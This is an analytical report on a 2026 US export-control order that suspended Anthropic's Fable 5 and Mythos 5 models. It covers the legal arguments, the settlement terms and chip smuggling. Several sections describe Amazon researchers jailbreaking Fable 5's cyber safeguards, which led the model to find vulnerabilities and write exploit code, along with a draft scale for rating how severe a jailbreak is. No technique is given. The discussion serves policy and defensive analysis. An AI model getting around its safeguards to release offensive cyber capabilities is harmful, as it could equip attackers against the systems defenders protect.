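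Anthropic had no notice. With a few months, it might have collected identity documents or asked business customers to vouch for their staff. If it had kept the service open to Americans that night, every foreign user who gained access would have been a possible violation. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to exclude foreign users was to shut off access for everyone.

Rozenshtein points out that a control on Anthropic's foreign staff might also stop some of the researchers who could repair the model from working on it.

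In its next letter, two weeks later, Commerce approved a list of organisations "and their foreign national employees" to use Mythos 5, so nobody had to establish the nationality of each user. That works for about a hundred institutions that Anthropic deals with by name, but it would not have worked for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up to use.

### Two accounts of the same Friday

The fullest public statement of the government's case was a 13 June post on X by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who by then co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes it in detail. Sacks said it was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least some of it is second-hand.

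| Point in dispute | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | The jailbreak broke through the barrier between Fable and Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities, which is serious by any definition (Sacks) | The jailbreak was narrow, turned up minor vulnerabilities and gave no help that only Mythos could give |
| Rival models | No other model reaches the level of Mythos, so no other model poses the same threat (an official, to Axios) | Rival models gave similar results, and the government left them on sale |
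| The request | Officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused | Officials demanded withdrawal within 90 minutes and did not explain the threat |
| The motive | The administration acted reluctantly, and earlier disputes had nothing to do with it (Sacks) | The order was disproportionate and probably a misunderstanding |

Despite the differences shown in the table, both sides agree that Amazon got past the safeguards, that the government asked for a withdrawal, and that Anthropic kept both models running until it had a legal order.

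Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, following Politico, describes about a day of efforts by Bessent, Lutnick and others to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government's warning was completely unexpected. Both accounts may be partly right, because Anthropic already knew about the flaw from Amazon but may not have known that officials considered it a national security threat. On 12 June, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

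Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to fix the flaw also needs qualifying. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in ninety minutes, so by Friday afternoon withdrawing the model was the only part of the request it could have met in time. But it could have paused Fable 5 for a weekend while it investigated, and it chose not to. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the whole affair.

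Anthropic judged the jailbreak's severity by what it had produced, while the administration seems to have worried more about the capabilities that the safeguards were meant to block. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. But while a hole in a weak model's safeguards exposes little, one in Fable 5's might, with more work, have exposed what Anthropic itself describes as the most effective system in existence for finding and exploiting software flaws.

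That worry is reasonable, but the government has published no evidence that the hole led to anything dangerous. Anthropic's evidence is public, though the company ran the tests itself and had a large stake in the result. Its first account was also incomplete. In its 12 June statement, the company mentioned only that the model had identified vulnerabilities. It did not mention the exploit code, the detail most helpful to the government's case, until its 30 June post. Anthropic still has the stronger technical argument, partly because the government has not made one in public.

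When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate three days after launch, which makes the government's position harder to follow. However, only Anthropic has reported CAISI's opinion, and even extraordinarily strong safeguards can be too weak for what they protect.

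The government may also have had a reason that it did not give Anthropic. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Unlike the jailbreak, this suspicion would explain why the order emphasized foreign nationals and why it included Mythos 5. A jailbreak is just as useful to an American criminal, and Mythos 5 was available only to trusted partners and had fewer safeguards to bypass.

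A political motive is harder to confirm or rule out. Sacks denied any connection with the company's earlier quarrels with the administration, but Rozenshtein notes that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter on 18 June whether the department had tested all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A clear yes, supported by the test results, would have done more to dispel suspicion of a political motive than any denial.

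### Security researchers

Most specialists who commented publicly sided with Anthropic. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, and that the model had done the kind of work defenders need from it.

Her argument rests on the fact that defenders have to find the holes in their software before they can close them, and attackers look for the same holes. Security teams also write proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate a flaw, to understand what they have to fix. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon was mainly concerned that Fable 5 would write these. A rule against such help would hinder defenders as well as attackers, and attackers can switch to a model without that restriction.

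Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. It had over 40 signatories by the evening of Sunday 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later. They said other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi, could do the same things, and warned that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders "without a good reason", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model in a demonstration that week to take over a machine completely with ransomware.

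These people know the subject but are not neutral. Several run companies that sell security products, and a ban on a powerful tool for finding flaws directly affects their work. Moussouris gave her opinion at Anthropic's request. According to Axios, the administration responded by casting her as a "radical Democrat", which does not bear on whether she had read the report correctly. She had earlier helped the Defense Department set up its programme to reward people who report flaws.

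Other outside observers were more sympathetic to the government. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that the Amazon researchers and those at several other companies apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. It adds that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis says the order may have reflected a legitimate concern or been a disproportionate mistake.

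### The settlement

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many experts say no developer knows how to build. By Thursday 18 June, Politico was reporting work on a deal. Some websites claim that access returned that day with nationality checks, but the House members complained in their letter of the same date that the model was still unavailable.

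Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, two weeks after it was issued. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 without a licence and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of institutions "at any time".

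On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited a BIS evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-control term for the risk that a product reaches people who should not have it. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The product line has stayed on sale since, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes its latest version.

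DW, relying on a copy of the letter that Reuters saw, says that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic's own post gives more detail:

- A new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.
- Designated government partners get expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. They can test the safeguards as well as the model, with Anthropic's staff working alongside them.
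- Anthropic tells the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of malicious use, and shares its reports on such threats before it publishes them.
- Anthropic sets up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provides computing power for its tests.
- Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it says its commitments combine that work with new proposals. The classifier was the only change an ordinary customer would notice. It wrongly flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, which bears out Moussouris's warning that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

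The severity scale may matter more in the long run, because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people can get hold of it. A jailbreak would score high on all four if it gave even experts help they could find nowhere else, worked at the first attempt against many kinds of target, and could be copied from a website by anyone.

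Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion because, on Anthropic's evidence, weaker models could do the same. This is essentially the argument Anthropic made against the order, so if the government accepts the scale, it also accepts the argument. The criterion is still sensible, but the draft doesn't address the government's worry. It scores what a jailbreak makes possible today, not what it suggests about how long the remaining safeguards will hold.

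### What the order changed

The case is a very clear test of whether a government can enforce restrictions on frontier AI. Officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and failed. They then sent a letter backed by legal penalties, and Anthropic took the model offline that evening and kept it off until Commerce relented. Anthropic had a great deal to lose by disobeying, because it had just filed to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion.

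Because the order was imprecise, Americans lost access too, but a more precise order might have been less effective. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, every American would have kept access to a model with a known weakness in its safeguards. The shutdown addressed the jailbreak only because it went further than the letter required.

Whether the order made anyone safer depends on disputed facts. If Anthropic's tests are right, it reduced the danger very little, because attackers could get the same help from models that stayed available. If the jailbreak might have led to Mythos's full abilities, the shutdown gave Anthropic 18 days to fix it. The order probably also sped up the new classifier, since Anthropic regarded the behaviour as routine defensive work and might not otherwise have hurried to block it. Nobody has pointed to an attack that used the jailbreak or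 that the shutdown prevented. This is weak evidence either way, since Fable 5 had been out for only three days and any intelligence on the subject would be secret.

The order's downsides are easier to see. Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which presumably counts everyone who could have used it, not just those who did. Most of them lost access to a new product for a few weeks and still had the company's older models. For some, that was a real loss. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that its reviewer had to stop a software project. Fable 5 had been making solid progress on it, and the older models were much less accurate.

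Defenders had more to lose, because Project Glasswing's partners were using Mythos 5 to repair their own systems and could not do so for two weeks. Foreign partners waited longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating to restore their access on 30 June. European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares the risk of losing foreign buyers with what happened under earlier controls on American satellites and encryption.

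Developers may also have learned the wrong kind of caution. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. A company that fears losing its main product over a single reported flaw has a reason to remove useful abilities along with dangerous ones. It may become less willing to let a partner like Amazon look for flaws. There is no sign of that in this case so far, and Anthropic has since started a programme inviting outsiders to report flaws.

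Much of the damage came from the government's lack of milder remedies. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has neither a trusted, standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models nor proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. An official with wider powers could have given Anthropic a week to block the technique, or required closer monitoring in the meantime. In June the government's only options were a phone call, which Anthropic could ignore, and a binding export control.

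Anthropic objected to the order in public but did not ask a court to stop it. A customer sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". The threat of penalties was enough to make Anthropic comply that evening, but the case leaves open whether a judge would have upheld the order, whether Anthropic would have kept obeying if the shutdown had lasted for months and threatened its business, and what a developer with less to lose would have done.

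## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Lawyers disagree about whether a person abroad who uses a model hosted in the United States is receiving an export. Export-control law regulates the movement of goods, software and technology. To require a licence, the Commerce Department has to identify an item that the law covers and an act that exports it. Both are obvious when a company ships a machine tool abroad. When someone in Toronto types a question into a model that runs on a server in the United States, the weights stay on the server and only text comes back.

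Commerce assumed in its letter of 12 June 2026 that using a hosted model counts as an export. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented extension of laws on technology transfers to the "mere usage" of AI models. Commerce has a good argument that it can control a model's weights, and a fair one that it can control some dangerous answers. Its claim to control all foreign use of a model, on which the June order depended, is much weaker.

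### The provisions behind the letter

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cites section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers under that act. Both sections depend on definitions elsewhere in the regulations. The wording in the table comes from the U.S. Code, BIS's text of section 744.22, BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15* (2016) and, for the last two rows, Harvard Law Review's analysis.

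| Provision | In plain terms |
|---|---|
| ECRA, section 4817(b)(1) | Commerce must control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that an interagency process has identified as essential to national security. It can impose an interim control by informing one person that an export needs a licence. |
| EAR, section 744.22 | BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence to export any item under the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. |
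| EAR, section 734.13 | An export means sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, or releasing technology or source code, "but not object code", to a foreign person inside the country. |
| EAR, section 734.15 | A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. |
| EAR, section 734.7 | The regulations do not cover technology or software that is already widely available to the public. |
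| EAR, section 772.1 | Technology is information that people need to develop, produce or use an item. Foreign persons include people who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and organisations incorporated abroad. |

Section 4817 gives Commerce broad power, but only over technologies that the government has already identified. The President leads the identification process with the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. They must allow a period for public comment and consider what other countries are developing and whether a control would limit the technology's spread.

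Neither Harvard Law Review nor the law firm Mayer Brown mentions such a finding about Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Kessler testified that there was no interagency review, but that testimony concerned only the letter, so an earlier finding about the technology may exist. Without one, it is hard to see how section 4817(b)(1) could authorise the order.

Section 744.22 applies to "any item subject to the EAR", so BIS does not have to put the item on its control list first. Its scope depends on where the item might end up, and Canada is not among the listed countries.

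### The same question from Toronto and San Jose

Suppose a Canadian programmer asks Fable 5 to find a bug in a page of her own code, and the model answers. She does this first from Toronto and later from San Jose, California, where she has taken a job on a temporary visa.

When she is in Toronto, Commerce has to show that an item left the United States. When she is in San Jose, nothing crosses a border, so Commerce has to rely on the deemed export rule and show that Anthropic released technology or source code to her. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists permanent residents and "protected individuals" as exempt, so the rule would stop applying to her if she became either.

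**If the weights are the controlled item**, Anthropic needs no licence to answer her in either city, because she never receives them. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls. Sending her the files in Toronto would be an export, and giving her a copy in San Jose would probably be a deemed export to Canada. A control on weights therefore affects foreign engineers at Anthropic who work directly with the weights, but not ordinary customers.

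The law is not quite certain even for the engineers. The deemed export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, which is translated from the source code that programmers write. People can read source code but mostly cannot read object code. Weights are long lists of numbers that only a computer can make much use of, so someone could argue that they are closer to object code.

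If the model as a whole is the controlled item, Commerce has trouble establishing both a controlled item and an act of export. The letter imposes the licence requirement on the two models by name, without singling out their weights. According to Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before anyone had this kind of model in mind. More importantly, the letter does not identify any item that people need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use.

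Suppose a court accepted the model as an item anyway. In Toronto, the programmer gets an answer while the model stays in the United States, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has sent the model anywhere. In San Jose, there would be an export only if Anthropic revealed the underlying technology to her. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release either. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

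The exclusion of object code makes the San Jose case even harder for Commerce. Under the deemed export rule, an employer in California can give a Canadian employee a complete copy of a program as object code without a licence, although showing her the source code might require one. It would be odd if she needed a licence to send questions to a program on someone else's computer. The exclusion would not apply if she were in Toronto, because sending object code out of the country is still an export.

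**If the answers are the controlled item**, there is an act that can count as an export, because Anthropic sends text to Toronto and has a written exchange with the programmer in San Jose. Commerce then has to show that the text is "technology" under the EAR. Rozenshtein suggests that the definition arguably covers answers that help someone develop or use items the EAR already control, such as software for cyberattacks. If so, detailed instructions for building an intrusion tool might need a licence in both cities. An explanation of a bug in the programmer's own code normally would not, nor would an answer that repeated a published manual.

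A control on answers comes closest to the government's concern, but it does not match the order. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter does not mention individual answers or specify which controlled items they might help someone make. The order blocked the programmer's harmless question along with any dangerous ones.

### Commerce's best case

Commerce could defend the wider order as a precaution. If the jailbreak worked, nobody could know in advance which foreign user would extract a controlled answer, so the only sure way to prevent an unlicensed export was to stop foreign use until Anthropic had repaired the safeguards. Loveless, an export lawyer, makes roughly this argument in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless finds the government's case persuasive and describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, with the technical merits left for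 later.

This argument has some legal support. Congress expressly allowed interim controls, and judges are often reluctant to overrule officials about threats to national security. The argument is stronger for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and might help a foreign user with a cyberattack without any jailbreak. For Fable 5, as Rozenshtein points out, the argument depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the two sides disputed.

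Commerce could also point to distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce most of what a model does, Commerce might argue, then giving people access to it amounts to giving them the technology. Anthropic could hardly dismiss the risk, because it has frequently warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities this way. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report, based on a single source, that officials feared an adversary might distil Mythos.

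Harvard Law Review responds that a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, though slowly and with difficulty, and the EAR do not treat that possibility as a release. It questions why the possibility of distillation should be treated as one.

The distillation argument also justifies less than Commerce needs. The programmer does not copy the model by asking one question, and a limit on mass querying would address the threat without shutting her out. Distillation does give the government a reason to fear that a hostile military will acquire a model's abilities, but under section 744.22 a risk of diversion only allows BIS to require a licence for something that is already an export.

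### What BIS had told cloud companies

In January 2009, BIS answered a similar question about companies that rent out computing power over the internet. It concluded that the service fell outside the EAR because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (BIS 2009). The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, which Anthropic would have had to do in June 2026 to keep Fable 5 running for Americans.

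BIS applied this reasoning to a cloud company's own staff in a January 2011 opinion, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports". It said the company did not need deemed-export licences for the foreign administrators who maintained its systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) explains that BIS generally made the cloud user responsible for complying with export rules. The opinion would not help Anthropic much with its foreign researchers, because the weights they handle belong to Anthropic, not to a customer.

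BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers a service much more like a hosted model. Customers used all of a program's features on the provider's server, without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, even when a foreign government used encryption software that was subject to special restrictions. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context", without explaining what it meant.

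According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on these opinions, and BIS still had all three on its website in June 2026. Commerce can answer that each opinion covers only the facts before BIS at the time, and BIS explicitly warned of this in the 2009 opinion. The provider in that case rented out machines and could not see what its customers ran on them, whereas Anthropic supplies the capability itself.

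That reply works less well against the 2014 opinion, because the storefront also supplied the software. Commerce's best response to that opinion is to rely on the unexplained remark about technology. The remark leaves room for a control on dangerous answers, but it seems a weak basis for requiring a licence before a foreigner can ask anything.

### A military-intelligence clause applied to everyone

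Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence bodies in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and in countries under the strictest American controls, such as Iran and North Korea. It defines these bodies as the intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces or national guard, and lists Russia's GRU among its examples. When the section applies, BIS refuses licence applications by default.

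Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities give BIS a factual basis for seeing an unacceptable risk. But the firm calls it unprecedented to use that risk to justify a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The requirement covers even the programmer in Toronto, who has no evident connection with anyone on the list.

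Commerce could reply that the clause also covers diversion and applies to the listed bodies "wherever located". A GRU officer in Toronto could open an account under a false name, so blocking addresses in Russia would not remove the danger. This is a reasonable argument for checking customers more carefully. It is a weaker argument for the order, which applied to every export of both models, because the clause refers to "specific exports".

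Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used is-informed letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China. Commerce had not used these letters this broadly before.

Section 4817, the other provision cited in the letter, has no fixed list of countries. But it depends on the earlier finding, and it requires Commerce to consider restricted countries and likely users when deciding how strict a control should be. A court would probably want at least one of the two provisions to support the whole order by itself.

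### Published information and free speech

According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have been exempt under section 734.7, which covers widely available software. The public could buy access to Fable 5, which supports this argument, but they received only its answers and could not obtain the model itself. The exemption therefore fits ordinary answers better than it fits Fable 5. It fits Mythos 5 even less well, because Anthropic restricted that model to selected partners.

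Sanctions law contains a similar exemption. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, does not allow controls on "informational materials", such as books and films. The EAR generally lack this limit, as Harvard Law Review notes, but section 4817(b)(4) of ECRA forbids Commerce to use its power over emerging technologies on any technology that the IEEPA exemptions describe. By relying on section 4817, Commerce may therefore have made the limit relevant to the dispute.

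Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the order, argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. But the exemption for such materials has traditionally protected works that already exist, and Fable 5 generates an answer only after somebody asks a question.

Both exemptions reflect the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which litigants used in the 1990s to challenge export controls on encryption software. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that the licensing rules for encryption source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before a final ruling. Hoefer therefore goes too far in writing that those disputes settled that the government can control intangible code.

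The Canadian programmer would have a stronger free-speech claim living in San Jose than in Toronto, because the Constitution generally protects foreigners who live in the United States but not those abroad. An American customer could claim a right to receive Fable 5's answers. But the letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, so the customer would have to persuade a judge that the government was responsible for the shutdown even though it went further than the government's order.

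### Three chances to settle the question

Legion makes software that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases. It is based in San Jose but has developers in Canada, and the order cut off their access to Fable 5. The company sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. NDTV reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set the order aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the general rules for how federal agencies act.

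Legion was well placed to bring the case because it had a Canadian team. The government could have blamed Anthropic for cutting off Americans, but the letter applied directly to developers in Canada. Winning would still have been difficult, because ECRA exempts most actions taken under it from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution. A court might have found that the order rested on a doubtful reading of the law and still declined to set it aside.

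No judge had to decide whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Sawicki (2026) reported a week later that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims.

Tech Jack Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls* reports that a few House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, asking him to justify the order in law. Their letter could not compel an answer or settle what the statute means.

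The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, could settle more of the question. It would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to items covered by the EAR. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have this power, since otherwise there would be little need for the bill. WilmerHale adds that BIS itself had advocated passing it, apparently because BIS thought the law had to change. The bill and BIS's support for it are good evidence of what people in Washington believed, but they do not prove what ECRA means, because legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

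The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it did pass, it would mainly address the objection that remote use is not an export, and Commerce would still have to show that a model is an item under the EAR.

### The control on model weights

For most of this period the EAR contained a specific control on model weights. BIS gives each type of item on its control list an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration created ECCN 4E091 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to manage the worldwide spread of advanced chips and models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* says the entry covered closed weights, which are weights the developer has not published. The rule took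 effect on 13 January, and companies generally had to comply from 15 May.

The letter E marks entries for technology, so BIS evidently regarded weights as technology, not merely software. Mayer Brown notes that the rule did not specify whether a whole model was also technology.

The Trump administration stopped the rule two days before the compliance date. In a press release on 13 May 2025, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. A press release cannot remove a regulation, and the entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS formally deleted it on 19 November 2026, along with a related provision on products made abroad.

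Several commentaries give an earlier date. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025, while Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office. Morrison Foerster distinguishes the 2025 announcement from the formal rescission in 2026, and notes that in between, companies were unsure which parts of the rule were still valid.

ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations when Lutnick signed the letter, although Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce was unlikely to have used a list entry against Anthropic in June because the Trump administration had already rescinded the relevant one. Commerce could have tried to use the entry, but only by reversing its policy of not enforcing it. Even then, the entry would not have justified cutting off the programmer, because she never received the weights.

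### What authority remains

Model weights can still be subject to export control even though ECCN 4E091 was deleted. Section 744.22 applies to items whether or not they are on the control list, so BIS could require a licence if a developer planned to send weights to a customer with links to Chinese military intelligence. This is the least controversial use of export law against a frontier model, because a file moves from one party to another.

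Commerce could also send another letter like the one in June. The next developer to receive one would have to obey it or risk penalties while a judge decided.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on its control list, to publish the technical thresholds at which a model becomes a concern. Developers would then know whether the rule covered their models, and rivals with equally capable models would face the same rule. The item being controlled would be much clearer, but Commerce would still have to explain why answering a question counts as exporting it.

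For a few kinds of work, Commerce does not have to show an export. According to the 2009 cloud opinion, an American company needs a licence for a service if it knows that the service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable. The rule could cover a hosted-model company whose own monitoring had flagged a customer for designing a missile in one of the restricted countries, but it would not cover the Canadian programmer.

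Sanctions law is another possible basis because it can cover services directly, and the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already apply to some cloud-based services. Harvard Law Review nonetheless considers IEEPA an even weaker basis for the June order than the EAR. The exemption for informational materials applies, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on information technology is also a poor fit because it targets imports from foreign adversaries.

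In its November chip rule, BIS claims authority over remote access to computing hardware without waiting for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale questions whether ECRA gives BIS all of that authority. If courts accept BIS's claim, Commerce will have a stronger argument that it can also control access to models.

The effects would go well beyond AI developers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that they may have to check both the employees who log in to a controlled model and every internal tool that passes requests to it. A business in San Jose could make a deemed export to Canada if a Canadian employee asked its coding software for help after the software had automatically switched to the newest model.

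## Where a state can enforce: chips, hosted models and open weights

Even an order that a court would uphold works only if somebody within the government's reach has to obey it. A government can act on the chips that train and run a frontier model, on the company that hosts it, or on copies of its weights, and its chances of success differ greatly among the three. People who claim that software escapes national control tend to overlook these differences.

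| Target | Who has to obey | How officials find a breach | How people evade the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few chip designers and manufacturers, server makers, exporters and data-centre operators | Sales records, customs data and visits to data centres | Front companies, shipment through third countries, renting instead of buying |
| Hosted models | The developer and any cloud company that sells access | By trying to use the model, or by inspecting the developer's customer records | False locations and identities, resold accounts, a switch to a rival model |
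| Open weights | The developer before publication; afterwards, everyone who holds a copy | Mostly by luck, unless someone offers the model to the public | Copying the files, or downloading them from a site abroad |

### Chips

Chips are the part of the AI industry most likely to have a physical chokepoint. Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier developers use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. A standard server with eight of these chips weighs about 130 kilograms and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The United States claims authority over many chips made abroad, on the grounds that their manufacturers use American technology.

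The United States began restricting exports of the chips to China in October 2022, but people still smuggle them. By November 2026, American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarised in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

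The alleged methods are unsophisticated. In one case, the Department of Justice says, three people used the names of Thai companies as supposed buyers. In October 2023 one of them ordered 750 servers from a Californian supplier for about $170 million, and 600 of these contained a chip that needed an export licence. Prosecutors in Florida describe another scheme, which the department says ran from September 2023 to November 2025. Most of these accusations have not yet gone to trial, but Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. Officials seized $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025).

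The largest suspected case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company. Commerce began investigating it in 2024, after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June they inspected the company's premises with Singaporean police. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. But according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says Commerce gave it permission to ship to Megaspeed.

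An investigation published in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China, which would be tens of thousands of chips. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, and the two departments announced no charges when they confirmed their criminal investigation in November 2026.

Prosecutions are a poor measure of how much smuggling happens, because they cover only what officials found. They do show that officials can trace smuggled chips with help from the seller's records and a foreign police force, but that this is slow. Commerce spent about a year on Megaspeed before its agents visited, whereas anyone with an account could tell within hours that Anthropic had switched off Fable 5.

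### Renting the chips instead

Instead of smuggling advanced chips, a Chinese company could rent time on them in another country, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that companies did so. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes partly to data centres built to serve customers in China. Imports alone don't show who used the chips, since American companies also build data centres in the region.

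The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. According to a New York Times report described in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, a Malaysian data centre called A201 is expected to supply a large Chinese technology company and is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers.

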